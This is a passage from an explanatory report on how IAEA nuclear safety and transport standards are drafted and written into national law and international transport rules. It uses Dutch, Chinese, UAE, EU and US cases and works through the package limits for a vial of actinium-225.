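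The evidence contradicts his second statement. WNTI opposed a ban on using certain packages built to the 1985 rules, starting at the end of 2035. It argued that good maintenance could keep them safe and that "there is no justification for a forced reloading of radioactive waste". The Agency kept the date, which addressed a French safety concern, because otherwise "these old packages could be used indefinitely". It also noted that the only objection at that stage came from an observer. WNTI lists the ban among the main changes in the published edition. The Agency also refused to delete a German addition on radiation from material that escapes from a package in an accident.

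Of WNTI's 21 comments in the table, the Agency accepted 15, mostly corrections of typing errors or unclear wording, and rejected six. WNTI had linked all but one of them to the Agency's answer to an earlier comment, which made it hard to dismiss them as new proposals. A regulator with few staff may lack the advantage of knowing the procedure this well. But the table covers only a late stage, and industry may have had more influence in the many working-group meetings that Malésys described.

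Industry can also make its case through governments. Canada's argument on the medical limits drew on a position paper from CORAR, an association of companies that make radioactive medicines. The argument failed even though two governments supported it.

### Delay and later use

Some questions take far longer than one revision to settle. Malésys's first IAEA meeting, in 1993, was about how to classify certain low-activity materials, and in November 2025 the transport committee agreed that the subject needed more work. The Agency has sometimes responded to fast-changing subjects by writing less about them. Its experts could not update the guidance on power plant software fast enough to cover a growing list of topics, so the newer guide focuses on basic recommendations that change little.

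The Commission wants standards to be written and approved faster, according to the long-term plan it approved in May 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The plan recommends setting the time for each standard according to its novelty, complexity and importance for safety. It also recommends keeping standards stable, because states copy parts of them into their regulations, and waiting until knowledge of a new subject is mature before writing a guide on it. These aims partly conflict. A faster process would help the Agency respond to new technology, but frequent new editions would give national regulators more rules to update.

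Drafting a standard also prepares regulators to use it. Officials who have argued over a paragraph know why it is there, and they have had a chance to remove anything that would not fit their own legal system. Tonhauser's explanation for opening the committees suggests that the Agency expected this effect. The effect is hard to measure because countries with well-staffed regulators are more likely both to attend the meetings and to be able to adopt the rules.

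Taking part in drafting a standard does not commit a state to following it. In its comment on the medical limits, the United States wrote that it would rather see SSR-6 changed than have "individual member states implementing policy solutions that deviate from SSR-6". After the Agency rejected the comment, states could still adopt such policies.

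## Putting a standard into national law

A government that wants to use an IAEA standard has to give it a legal form. The form determines who can change the rule later and whether the regulator can penalise an operator for ignoring it. Five methods are common, and countries often combine them.

| Method | Legal effect | Cost | Risk of going out of date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a fixed edition | That edition becomes national law | Little drafting, but an amendment for every new edition | High | Dutch order on quality assurance, 2004 |
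| Cite the current edition | New editions apply automatically | Very little | Low | Canada's transport regulations, 2015 |
| Copy with amendments | A national rule, mostly in IAEA wording | Line-by-line review and often translation | High unless someone tracks IAEA revisions | China's design code |
| Write national rules from the standard | A national rule in the regulator's own words | High, because it needs expert staff | High, and harder to notice | United Arab Emirates |
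| Attach the standard to a licence | Binds one operator | Low for one plant, high for many | Depends on how often the regulator updates the licence | Borssele plant, Netherlands |

If a law cites a fixed edition of a standard, a company that spends several years applying for a reactor licence knows which edition its design has to meet. The drawback is that the law doesn't follow later editions until someone amends it. Citing whichever edition is current avoids this, but an IAEA decision can then change national law without any vote or consultation in the country itself, and the rules may change while an application is under way. That is probably easier to accept for transport, where one shipment may have to satisfy several countries, than for a reactor that takes ten years to build.

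If a regulator copies a standard, its staff can compare the two texts directly when a new edition appears. A regulator that writes its own rules can fit them better to its legal system, but after a few years it may be hard to trace each rule back to the standard. Licence conditions are the most direct method, since the regulator can tailor them to the plant and usually change them without new legislation, but it has to repeat the work for every reactor.

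### The Dutch order of 2004

The Netherlands has used every method in the table except citing the current edition, although it has only one operating power reactor, at Borssele. In 1989 two ministries issued the first *Nucleaire Veiligheidsregels* (nuclear safety rules), or NVRs, developed from IAEA codes and guides. A notice in the government gazette, the Staatscourant's *Veiligheidsrichtlijnen ontwerp kerncentrales vastgesteld* (1999), lists fifteen more on reactor design, each labelled as an adaptation of a particular IAEA guide. The IAEA replaced one of those guides, on emergency power, only five years later.

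For quality assurance, the checks and records that show whether people have done safety work properly, the government cited the IAEA texts directly. Ministerie van VROM's *Regeling kwaliteitsborging kerncentrales* (2004), an order from the environment ministry, requires in its one operative sentence that nuclear power plants comply with the 1996 edition of an IAEA code and twelve guides, as amended in an annex. The ministry left out two guides in the series, on research and site selection, because the first was not a government task and the second mattered only for new plants.

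The most important amendment is to section 102 of the code. It legally requires the licensee to follow the guides, which the IAEA wrote as recommendations, unless the licensee can justify that its own methods "give at least the same level of safety and quality", or that the guidance does not apply or is impossible to follow at its plant.

Other amendments change "should" to "shall" in specific sections, including ten in the guide on inspection and testing, fourteen in the guide on operation and three in the guide on decommissioning. In the testing guide, the ministry made the change only for matters relevant to safety. According to its explanatory notes, it reviewed each "should" critically but kept most of them, partly because the amended section 102 already required the operator to act.

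The order does not settle whether an operator may depart from the sentences it did change. An operator could argue that section 102 still allows this, because the section covers everything in the guides. The regulator could reply that a sentence with "shall" is no longer guidance. A drafter who copies this technique should state which reading applies.

The annex contains many smaller changes:

| IAEA text | Dutch amendment | Effect |
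|---|---|---|
| Code, section 104 | The licensee has final responsibility and needs an adequate organisation | Stops a letterbox company from holding the licence |
| Code, section 201 | The plant must control organisational changes that could affect safety | Treats staff cuts like changes to equipment, an idea from a British licence condition |
| Code, section 304 | The original designer, or an equally qualified body, must approve design changes | Keeps knowledge of the design available |
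| Code, annex | The annex becomes an "Appendix" | Makes explanatory text part of the code |
| Document control guide, section 317 | The word "written" disappears from the rule on acknowledging receipt | Lets staff confirm electronically that they have the right version |
| Assessment guide, section 202 | The regulator may inspect and audit the plant and its suppliers | Gives the Dutch regulator a power that an IAEA guide cannot confer |
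| Operation guide, section 341, on software | "Periodically" becomes "adequately" | Replaces a regular interval with a judgement |

One Dutch amendment goes against the IAEA's approach. The code allowed "grading", which means putting more effort into the items that matter most for safety, but the amendment reads, "In stead of grading a sufficient high generic quality level is applied". The ministry explained most of its changes to the code, but not this one. Under another amendment in the annex, a graded approach "is used where appropriate", so the order seems to contradict itself.

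The ministry did not translate the IAEA texts, arguing that they were very specific rules for a highly specialised group of readers, though the order requires the plant to write its own licence documents in Dutch. It also did not print the texts in the gazette, because they were long and, in its view, easy enough to find, but it kept copies for inspection at its nuclear department. The engineers at Borssele probably had no difficulty with this, but a resident who wanted to check whether the plant was obeying the law had to read technical English and apply a list of amendments section by section.

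### What replaced the Dutch rules

The 2004 order was still in force in December 2025, and the consolidated text from the Ministerie van VROM still cited the 1996 edition, which the IAEA had superseded in 2006 and again in 2016. The government reworded the order in 2010 to cover plants that can no longer produce nuclear energy, presumably with the closed reactor at Dodewaard in mind, but did not update the edition it cited.

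Most of the change has come through licences. According to the *Report to the 10th Review Meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025), by the Dutch regulator ANVS, the Dutch nuclear safety rules (NVRs) bind an installation only as far as its licence refers to them. This is hard to reconcile with the 2004 order, which, as worded, applies directly to power plants. ANVS considers licence conditions suitable for a country with so few installations, all of them different.

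The Borssele licence, ANVS's *Revisievergunning o.g.v. de Kernenergiewet* (2016), shows how such a condition can allow for a plant's age. Condition B.6 requires the operator, EPZ, to comply with a list of NVRs. EPZ must comply with the fourteen that concern design unless this "cannot reasonably be required". Borssele has been running since 1973, and some features of a reactor, such as the distance between safety systems, are very hard to change once it is built. ANVS also used the rules to assess changes to the plant. One test in its *Beoordelingsrapport vergunningsplichtige wijzigingsplannen en veiligheidsanalyses KCB* (2016) was whether the plans were detailed enough to satisfy an adapted IAEA guide.

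Licence conditions can also become outdated. When ANVS's *Ambtshalve wijzigingsvergunning o.g.v. de Kernenergiewet* (2018) amended the Borssele licence, condition B.6 still referred to the NVR version of NS-R-1, a design standard from 2000 that the IAEA had replaced in 2012. The same amendment introduced some newer European reference levels more practically. It gave EPZ six months to submit a plan with a reasonable timetable, and the new levels would bind EPZ once the approved period had ended. In April 2026, ANVS's *Kernenergiewetbeschikking* (2026) replaced the old conditions with a standardised set that attaches more modern IAEA standards. The decision did not authorise any changes to the plant.

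The Dutch first tried writing their own rules for new reactors, publishing a 134-page guideline in 2015. When ANVS later traced the origin of each line, it found that most came from a translation of German rules from 2012 and many others came word for word from IAEA standards, according to its *Toelichtend Verslag Herziening Handreiking VOBK 2025* (2025). Officials sometimes had to consult the German to understand an unclear sentence. The IAEA had reviewed the draft in 2013 against five of its standards, all of which had been replaced by new editions or successors by 2025. Studies by the designers of three large reactors also found passages that were unclear or behind current practice.

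A country that buys its reactors abroad has less use for detailed rules of its own. The Netherlands has no industry that could build a whole nuclear installation, and each foreign design comes with its own technical rules. ANVS, the Dutch nuclear regulator, therefore believes it cannot set technical requirements before a company has chosen a design.

The new guideline, which ANVS adopted in December 2025, mostly refers to the IAEA standards instead of rewriting them. The public draft, ANVS's *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), cites each requirement document by number and revision and adds Dutch rules where the IAEA leaves a gap. For example, the IAEA requires safety systems to work without operators for a "sufficiently long" time, and the Dutch draft sets this at 30 minutes. The draft also requires a site to have enough supplies, such as fuel for its emergency generators, to support its safety functions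 for 72 hours, with a target of seven days.

The guideline is not binding, but under a policy rule from ANVS (2026) the regulator must normally use it to assess applications for new installations. An applicant may depart from it by showing an equivalent level of safety, much as under the 2004 order. The next step would be a binding regulation, which ANVS could make from 1 July 2027 under a draft decree, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Besluit tot wijziging van het Besluit kerninstallaties, splijtstoffen en ertsen*. The draft would repeal a 2017 ministerial regulation, but its articles do not mention the 2004 order.

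The guideline cites GSR Part 2, the IAEA's current standard on management, which requires a graded approach. The 2004 order rejects grading, at least in the main text of the code, and according to the draft guideline, binding law takes precedence over the guideline. Formally, a new power plant would therefore have to follow the 1996 text as amended by the ministry. ANVS would probably find a way around this, but repealing the order would be simpler.

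### Newcomers

Countries starting from scratch have no old rules to revise, but they have to build the institutions along with the law. The IAEA Safety Guide *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* recommends that they meet the standards progressively. It describes three phases before a first plant operates, lasting one to three, three to seven, and seven to ten years, or 11 to 20 years in total.

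The United Arab Emirates was near the fast end of that range. It published its nuclear policy in April 2008, passed a nuclear law in 2009 and connected its first reactor, at Barakah, to the grid in August 2020. Its regulator, FANR, wrote its own regulations from the IAEA requirements. This required experts, most of whom the country had to recruit from abroad. FANR's first director general, William Travers, had been a senior manager at the US nuclear regulator. FANR also used the South Korean regulator's review of a similar plant in Korea, so it did not have to assess every part of the design from scratch. Few newcomers can afford this approach, and a country with less money might do better to cite the standards and spend its budget on inspectors.

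China has stayed closer to the IAEA's wording. Its design code, HAF 102, is a binding regulation that the national regulator has revised several times to follow the IAEA design standard. The 2004 edition followed the IAEA's 2000 edition, and the 2016 edition followed the revised SSR-2/1 within the same year. A separate series of Chinese guides serves the same purpose as the IAEA's Safety Guides. Copying the IAEA standard made the code easy to update, but updates were not automatic, and China kept the 2004 edition for twelve years while it began building much of its present fleet.

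Ghana has a research reactor but no power reactor. Its most important change came in 2015, when parliament passed an act creating an independent Nuclear Regulatory Authority. Until then, the radiation regulator had been part of the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission, which also operated the research reactor. The act put into law the independence that GSR Part 1 requires.

### Help with drafting legislation

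The IAEA helps states write laws of this kind. At a government's request, IAEA lawyers explain which treaties and standards the law has to cover, comment on drafts and train officials. Since 2011 they have also run a two-week course, the Nuclear Law Institute. The IAEA's handbook on implementing legislation, which Tonhauser co-wrote in 2010, contains model clauses on subjects such as setting up a regulatory body, licensing, inspection and liability for accidents. A small justice ministry with no nuclear lawyer can base its first draft on these clauses.

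The usual advice is to put institutions, powers and basic duties in the act and leave technical detail to regulations, which a regulator can change more easily. Parliament may need years to amend an act, so a dose limit or a standard's edition number in the act is likely to go out of date. But an act can look complete long before anyone has written the regulations under it. Model clauses also need adapting. A clause that lets the regulator fine operators will achieve little if the constitution reserves fines for the courts.

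### Directive 2013/59/Euratom

Members of the European Union have less choice about radiation protection. Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which the Council of the EU adopted in December 2013, sets basic safety standards that every member state had to put into national law by 6 February 2018. It replaced five earlier directives. A state may choose the legal form but has to achieve the result the directive requires, and the European Commission can take it to court if it does not. The Commission took Italy to court in 2019 for missing the deadline.

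The directive and GSR Part 3 share the same structure and largely the same dose limits, including 1 millisievert a year for members of the public. Both draw on the 2007 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent scientific body, and the European Commission is one of the sponsors of GSR Part 3. They differ on some details, such as radon gas in workplaces, where the directive generally caps the national reference level at 300 becquerels per cubic metre and GSR Part 3 caps it at 1,000. An EU country that simply copied GSR Part 3 could therefore breach EU law.

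The Dutch decree that transposed the directive took effect on the day of the deadline. According to ANVS, it divided the rules into planned, emergency and existing exposure situations and introduced registration as an alternative to licensing. It also limits public exposure from any single source, such as a power plant, to 0.1 millisievert a year, which is stricter than the general limit for the public. The draft guideline for new reactors does not tell applicants to apply GSR Part 3, because ANVS considers that the decree already covers what that standard contains.

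The directive also binds states without nuclear power. Ireland, which prohibits generating electricity from nuclear fission, transposed most of it in regulations that took effect in February 2019, a year late. Ireland needed the regulations to cover X-ray machines, industrial radiation sources and radon. A similar directive on the safety of nuclear installations, last amended in 2014, also binds EU members.

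### Translation and staff

The Dutch could leave the IAEA texts in English because their engineers read English well. ANVS also kept its new guideline in English, partly because translating the standards, or mixing them with additions in Dutch, would increase the risk of errors. Other countries have to translate the texts, and many Safety Guides exist only in English. A translation can easily lose the difference between "shall" and "should". In German administrative law, *soll* normally imposes a duty except in unusual cases, so a translator who uses it for "should" may turn a recommendation into something close to a requirement.

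A lack of staff is harder to fix than a bad translation. India required clinics to register their medical X-ray machines, yet in 2012 its auditor general reported that about 91 percent of the country's 57,000 or so X-ray facilities were operating without registration. Better wording would not have helped much, since the regulator could hardly inspect facilities it had not registered. The same problem can affect a country that adopts a full set of IAEA standards at once, because the regulator has to check that operators meet each new "shall" requirement. A regulator with five inspectors may protect people better with a short set of rules on its most dangerous sources than with a complete translation of the series.

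## Making the transport regulations binding through sea, air and land rules

A radioactive package may pass through several countries in a day, whereas a reactor stays under one regulator. The IAEA estimates that radioactive material is shipped about 20 million times a year, according to its web page for the March 2026 *International Conference on the Safe and Secure Transport of Nuclear and Radioactive Material*. International organisations first adopt the IAEA's transport regulations, SSR-6, and most governments then receive them through treaties they have already joined. SSR-6 is therefore the IAEA safety standard that comes closest to world law, although its foreword describes it as non-binding, like the rest of the series.

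### Where the recommendation becomes an obligation

The IAEA sends each new edition of SSR-6 to a UN committee of experts on dangerous goods. The committee writes the Model Regulations, a set of recommended rules for cargoes from fireworks to lithium batteries, in which radioactive material is class 7. The Model Regulations do not bind anyone either. Other organisations then copy them into the modal rules, which cover one mode of transport each, and at this link the text becomes an obligation:

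| Mode | Rules | What makes them binding | Journeys covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | IMDG Code, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Regulation 3 in chapter VII of SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea | Mainly international voyages |
| Air | Technical Instructions, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Annex 18 to the Chicago Convention, paragraph 2.2.1 in the 2011 edition | International flights; recommended for domestic ones |
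| Road | ADR, a European agreement open to other states | Article 2 of ADR | Journeys between parties |
| Rail | RID, mainly European | Appendix C to COTIF, the convention on international rail transport | International journeys |

New editions take effect without each government ratifying them. Under Article VIII of SOLAS, an amendment to the IMDG Code takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A change to the annexes of ADR takes effect unless five parties, or a third of them if that is fewer, object within three months. ICAO's Council approves the Technical Instructions, and under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention a state that does not follow an international standard must notify ICAO of the difference. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by the new transport text, whereas its reactor rules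 stay the same until it chooses to adopt a new standard.

The treaties bind states, so a government needs national law to fine a shipper. Many governments copy the Model Regulations into their domestic rules (United Nations, 2025). In the European Union, Directive 2008/68/EC also applies ADR and RID to journeys within a single member state. The United States refers to the sea and air rules in its own regulations and has to update the references when new editions come out. PHMSA's *Harmonization with the United Nations Recommendations, International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code*, a 1998 rule from the US transport department, updated them so that international shipments could continue when the new editions took effect.

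The IAEA's web page for the previous edition, *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2018), describes the sea and air rules as "globally implemented and mandatory" and land transport as the responsibility of each government. This is a fair summary of the law, but it leaves out how long each step in adopting the rules takes and how much a government or an airline can add to them.

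### From the 1961 edition to the UN text

In 1959 the UN Economic and Social Council asked that the IAEA draft recommendations on transporting radioactive substances, and the Agency published the first edition in 1961. When the Board of Governors approved a revision in 1964, it authorised the Director General to apply the regulations to the Agency's own operations and those it assisted. The Board also had him recommend them to states and transport organisations as the basis for their rules. By 1969 many member states had adopted the regulations or based their own on them, according to WNTI's *Safety Regulations Governing Radioactive Materials Transport*, an industry fact sheet.

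Treaties gave the transport regulations legal force much later. IMO published the IMDG Code in 1965, but it remained a recommendation until it became mandatory under SOLAS in January 2004. ICAO adopted Annex 18 in 1981. A separate code for ships carrying used nuclear fuel, plutonium and high-level waste became mandatory in 2001. States and carriers had used the rules for decades before most of the legal obligations existed, which probably made the obligations easier to accept.

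Until the late 1990s the Model Regulations mostly referred readers to the IAEA for class 7, and each transport organisation adapted the IAEA's text itself. The United Nations' *Draft Amendments to the Model Regulation on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (1997) shows how the UN experts brought that text into the Model Regulations. The American expert rearranged the IAEA's 1996 edition to follow the order of the air rules, as the British expert had suggested. For example, tests for types of radioactive material went into the classification chapter. A table recorded where each IAEA paragraph had gone.

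The move also changed the content, as some IAEA definitions, such as "carrier" and "consignment", would now apply to all dangerous goods. The American expert proposed leaving out transport by post, which has its own convention. The expert also regarded much of the IAEA's detail on approval certificates as advice to governments, and moved it into a non-mandatory part of the book, changing "shall" to "should" dozens of times. The IAEA's statement that the authority "is responsible for assuring compliance" became a statement that it "should ensure compliance".

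If adopted unchanged, this draft would have weakened the text at the step meant to spread it. It was at least partly changed, as the current ADR again uses "shall" for what an application for approval has to contain. The new class 7 text appeared in the 1999 edition of the Model Regulations, and the modal rules followed from 2001. Since then, the organisations have mostly copied the UN text. ICAO's *Draft Amendments to the Technical Instructions to Align with the UN Recommendations* (2019) prints most of its changes under the number of the corresponding UN paragraph.

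### Which package a vial of actinium needs

Suppose a laboratory wants to fly a vial containing 1 gigabecquerel (GBq) of actinium-225 to a hospital abroad. One gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second. Doctors are testing actinium-225 against cancer, and this amount would be enough for roughly a hundred doses. Half of it decays every ten days, so sending it by ship is impractical.

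The package a shipment needs depends on two activity limits that SSR-6 sets for each radioactive substance. A1 is the most activity that a Type A package, the ordinary strong package, may hold if the material is in "special form", meaning a solid that does not disperse or a sealed capsule. A2 is the limit for all other material, including liquids.

The limits come from a calculation called the Q system, which Giantelli (2025) outlined for American state regulators in *Introduction to the International Atomic Energy Agency's "Regulations for the Safe Transport"*. Experts assume that an accident damages the package and calculate the dose to a person nearby by five routes, such as breathing in the contents or getting them on the skin. The limit is the activity that would give a reference dose of 50 millisieverts to the whole body, 500 to the skin or 150 to the lens of the eye, whichever is reached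 first. A substance that is dangerous mainly when inhaled can therefore have a high A1 and a very low A2. The current edition of the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025) sets A1 for actinium-225 at 4,000 GBq and A2 at 0.7 GBq.

The other package limits are multiples of these values. For actinium-225 in liquid form they work out as follows:

| Package | Rule | Limit, 2018 edition | Limit, 2025 edition |
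|---|---|---|---|
| None required (exempt consignment) | Fixed value | 0.00001 GBq | 0.00001 GBq |
| Excepted package | A2 ÷ 10,000 | 0.0006 GBq | 0.00007 GBq |
| Type A | A2 | 6 GBq | 0.7 GBq |
| Type B, by air | 3,000 × A2 | 18,000 GBq | 2,100 GBq |
| Type C, by air | Set by the approval certificate | Above Type B | Above Type B |

The 1 GBq vial fits in a Type A package under the 2018 edition but needs a more expensive Type B package under the 2025 edition. A Type A package only has to withstand minor mishaps, such as rain, stacking and a drop of about a metre, and the shipper can show this without a certificate from any authority. A Type B package has to survive a severe accident, simulated by a nine-metre drop onto a hard surface and half an hour in a fire at 800°C, and a national authority has to approve the design. A Type C package, for very large quantities shipped by air, has to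 withstand an hour of fire and, in a separate test, an impact at 90 metres per second.

The laboratory could avoid using a Type B package by dividing the vial's contents into two packages of 0.5 GBq, because the A2 limit applies to each package. This is lawful and makes some sense, since an accident is less likely to break open both packages than one, but it means more packages to handle.

For a package with several substances, the shipper divides each activity by its own limit and adds up the fractions, and the total may not exceed 1. A package with 400 GBq of iodine-131 (A2 of 800 GBq) and 300 GBq of molybdenum-99 (A2 of 600 GBq) has a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it can still be Type A. Any more of either would require Type B.

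### What the 2025 edition changes, and when

The 2025 edition contains the first general update of the A1 and A2 values since 1996. According to Giantelli, the new calculation changed about 44 percent of the A1 values and 54 percent of the A2 values. The update tightened the limits for some new medical treatments and slightly relaxed them for many established ones. For ten substances, the old limits rested on dose estimates that were more than ten times too low. One was lead-212, another candidate for cancer treatment, whose A2 fell from 200 GBq to 0.9 GBq. About 35 percent of the corrected values went up, including those for some of the most commonly shipped substances. The limit for iodine-131, which doctors use to treat thyroid disease, rose from 700 to 800 GBq.

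Shippers may use the 2018 limits until 31 December 2035 if their package meets the 2018 edition or, under extra conditions, an earlier one. This ten-year transition gives manufacturers time to design and certify more Type B packages, but until it ends regulators will allow some limits that their own experts consider more than ten times too high.

Most use of Type A and other packages that were built to the 1985 rules and did not need an approved design ends on the same date. Until then, the packages must meet current rules on management and transport, and they must not have been built or modified after 2003. A separate clause, with no end date, lets a package "continue in transport" if it was prepared before 31 December 2003. Owners of waste packed before 2004 may well rely on that clause.

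Packages built to approved 1985 designs, which include the stronger types, can stay in use after 2035 if every country on the route approves the design. Manufacturers may not start building new packages after 2028 to designs approved under the 1996 to 2012 editions, or after 2035 to designs approved under the 2018 edition. The 2025 edition also requires designers of sealed sources in special form to take ageing into account, and applicants for package approval to explain how they have done so. It relaxes a test criterion for packages with very little radiation at the surface.

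None of this binds airlines yet. The UN committee works in two-year periods, and the rules for each mode of transport take effect about two years after its decisions. The United Nations says the sea, air, road, rail and inland waterway rules all switched to the 23rd edition of the Model Regulations on 1 January 2025. According to ICAO's *Amendments to Part 6 of the Technical Instructions*, the air rules for 2027 and 2028 reflect decisions the committee took on 6 December 2024. The IAEA published the new SSR-6 a year after those decisions.

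The new text can therefore enter the Model Regulations in their 25th edition at the earliest. Giantelli's timetable had the Agency submitting it to the UN by March 2026, and the committee's two-year period ends in December 2026. If the committee accepts the text on that schedule, the usual pattern gives these dates:

| Rules | New IAEA text expected |
|---|---|
| ICAO Technical Instructions | 1 January 2029 |
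| ADR and RID | 1 January 2029, normally with six months' grace |
| IMDG Code | Optional in 2029, mandatory from 1 January 2030 |

The sea date comes from IMO's *IMDG Code Amendment Cycle 2025-2034*, a chart showing that each amendment is optional for a year, while the previous one can still be used, and then becomes mandatory. For example, the amendment mandatory in 2026 was optional in 2025.

The ten-year transition lasts only about seven years by air and six by sea, because the IAEA text fixes the end date while the start depends on the transport organisations. The laboratory can fly its vial in a Type A package until 2029 under the old rules, and probably until the end of 2035 under the transition. A company that hopes to use the higher iodine limit, however, can't put 750 GBq of iodine-131 in a Type A package on an international flight until the air rules change, even though the IAEA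 already considers this safe.

### Different clocks

National law adds further delays. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which shares the regulation of transport with the transport department, approved a rule aligning its packaging regulations with the IAEA's only in April 2026. The rule had still not appeared in the official gazette when Supko (2026) reported it in May in *North American Member News April 2026*. It was based on the 2018 edition, which the IAEA had replaced five months earlier.

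Canada is at the other extreme, because its transport regulations cite whichever IAEA edition is current. The new limits should therefore apply inside Canada about three years before they reach the air rules. A Canadian shipper can avoid a conflict by keeping to the 2018 limits, as long as they are not higher than the foreign ones. The transition period gives countries on different editions a set of limits that they can all accept for a while, a benefit that has little to do with building new packages.

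A regional agreement can take years to come into force. In 2019, Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay agreed new rules on moving dangerous goods by road, but these took effect only in February 2025, after all four had put them into national law. National rules still govern enforcement and emergency documents, according to IHMM's *Global DG Compliance Matrix 2026 Update* (2026), a guide for dangerous-goods professionals.

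### Why uniform rules are worth more at a border

An airline may carry packages from fifty countries on one aircraft, and its loading staff can't learn fifty labelling systems. Uniform rules let them treat every package with the same label in the same way. The same rules also help truck drivers crossing Europe and port workers receiving containers packed on another continent.

The rules on approvals save even more work because once one country's authority approves an ordinary Type B design, known as Type B(U), other countries accept the certificate without repeating the review. For riskier cases, such as most designs for material that could sustain a chain reaction, SSR-6 requires approval from every country on the route except those an aircraft only flies over. Accepting another authority's certificate is reasonable only if both authorities apply the same tests, so a country that rewrote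 the tests would lose much of the benefit. Governments therefore have a practical reason to keep the IAEA's wording for transport that they don't have for reactors.

SSR-6 also lets authorities approve a "special arrangement" for a shipment that cannot practicably comply with the rules, provided that the shipment is at least as safe overall as a compliant one and every country on the route agrees. A country may still impose its own requirements, and each design certificate must include a warning that it does not exempt the shipper from them.

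American rules on molybdenum-99 show the effects of departing from the IAEA's limits. Hospitals use it to produce technetium-99m, the most common radioactive material in medical scans. The IAEA's A2 is 600 GBq, but the NRC has long allowed 740 GBq for domestic shipments. A supplier can therefore send 700 GBq across the United States in a Type A package, but would need a Type B package to send the same amount to Canada. By the IAEA's method, a package at the American limit could give somebody in an accident nearly a quarter more than the reference dose.

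This exception has lasted through several IAEA editions without disrupting international trade, so uniformity cannot be as essential as its supporters sometimes suggest. But it applies only inside the country. American exporters and foreign airlines still use the international limit, and no other government has to accept the higher one. The case suggests states can set different rules for domestic journeys with little effect on anyone else, as long as they follow the common rules for packages that cross borders.

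China's deviation causes more trouble at handover. Its national standard, GB 11806-2019, took effect in April 2019 as a "modified adoption" of the IAEA's 2012 edition, which the Agency had already replaced. Code of China's English translation, *Safety Transportation Regulations for Radioactive Materials* (2019), lists only a few technical changes. The drafters replaced references to international standards with Chinese ones, adapted the section on approvals to Chinese practice and added a table matching each clause to the IAEA's.

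These changes look harmless, and the matching table helps foreign shippers. The age of the edition matters more. The 2012 edition had no specific limit for terbium-161, another substance being studied for cancer treatment, and the IAEA added one in 2018. Without a specific limit, a shipper has to use a cautious default of 20 GBq or get a value approved by every country on the route. A package containing 100 GBq could therefore arrive lawfully in Shanghai as Type A under the air rules, then exceed the default limit on the truck to the hospital. This unintended difference can cause more difficulty than the deliberate American one. Chinese officials may have a practical way around it, but a shipper would have to ask before sending the package.

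### Carriers that refuse lawful shipments

None of these treaties obliges a company to carry radioactive material, so a carrier can refuse a package that meets every rule in SSR-6. ICAO's Technical Instructions list "operator variations", in which airlines set stricter conditions than the rules or refuse whole classes of goods. IHMM tells sea shippers to check ports' and carriers' own requirements as well as the IMDG Code.

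Refusing radioactive cargo can be rational for a carrier. It is a tiny part of most carriers' business, yet staff need special training, and one frightening news story could cost more than years of such freight would earn. A captain or port manager may also simply not want the cargo on board or in port. The problem is serious enough that the IAEA set up an international steering committee on denials of shipment in 2006.

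A hospital may receive too little molybdenum-99 for its planned scans if its supplier has to find another airline, because the isotope loses more than a fifth of its activity in a day. Cobalt-60, used to sterilise medical equipment, lasts for years but usually travels by sea in heavy Type B packages, and few shipping lines and ports accept it. Training, insurance and a reliable contact at the national authority might do more than stricter rules to persuade carriers and ports, because they make it easier and less expensive to accept the material. Stricter rules would not necessarily reassure these companies, since the existing ones already account for severe accidents.

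## How established regulators adopt some standards and not others

A country that already regulates dozens of reactors has less use for an IAEA standard than a newcomer does. Its regulator has its own rules, and companies have spent decades building plants to fit them. Its officials therefore have to decide whether an IAEA requirement is enough of an improvement to justify changing their own rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees more than ninety power reactors, has adopted some IAEA ideas but not others. In July 2026 it proposed removing from its rules the principle that radiation doses be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), which the IAEA treats as fundamental.

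### How the NRC uses IAEA standards

By 2014, NRC staff were checking each proposed IAEA standard against current American regulations and guides, a process known as gap analysis, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Follow-up Report to the United States of America* (2014). Many of these staff also helped write the standards, so the NRC could try to close a gap by changing the IAEA's text before considering any change to its own. The NRC was also building a database that linked its guides to the corresponding IAEA standards, and it planned a separate comparison with the IAEA's requirements for power plant design.

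The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopts IAEA standards mostly through its Regulatory Guides, which describe methods its staff accept for meeting a regulation. Like the IAEA's Safety Guides, they mostly use "should", and a company may choose another method if it can show that the method satisfies the regulation. The guides are also much easier to change than the regulations.

The NRC's *Regulatory Guides* (2022), an internal directive, gives staff two ways to use an IAEA standard in a regulatory guide. If the standard is detailed enough, they can endorse it as an acceptable method, and a company that follows it no longer has to prove the method is adequate. If the standard is broadly worded, they can discuss it and explain how the American approach meets its intent. NRC requirements take precedence over any IAEA standard that conflicts with them. The NRC told its foreign reviewers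 that IAEA standards were often not detailed enough to use directly, so discussion is probably more common than endorsement. By early 2014, the NRC had included comparisons with international standards in about 33 final guides and 11 drafts.

American law favours other standards over the IAEA's. An act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" unless this is impractical or conflicts with other law. These include the standards of the International Organization for Standardization, but not the IAEA's. IAEA committees also work by consensus, but governments control the process, whereas companies and professional societies play a large part in writing the standards that the act favours. In its directive, the NRC (2016) calls IAEA standards "a useful point of reference" that it has no legal obligation to endorse, though it may do so after notifying the public and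 inviting comments.

The NRC's backfit rule limits it further. A backfit is a change that the regulator imposes on a plant or design it has already approved. Staff may require one only if the safety benefit is substantial and justifies the cost, or if the plant would otherwise lack adequate protection. In the United States, the regulator therefore has to show that an improvement is worth requiring, whereas under the IAEA's approach to old plants, the operator has to explain why it has not made a reasonably practicable improvement.

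### What foreign reviewers found in 2010 and 2014

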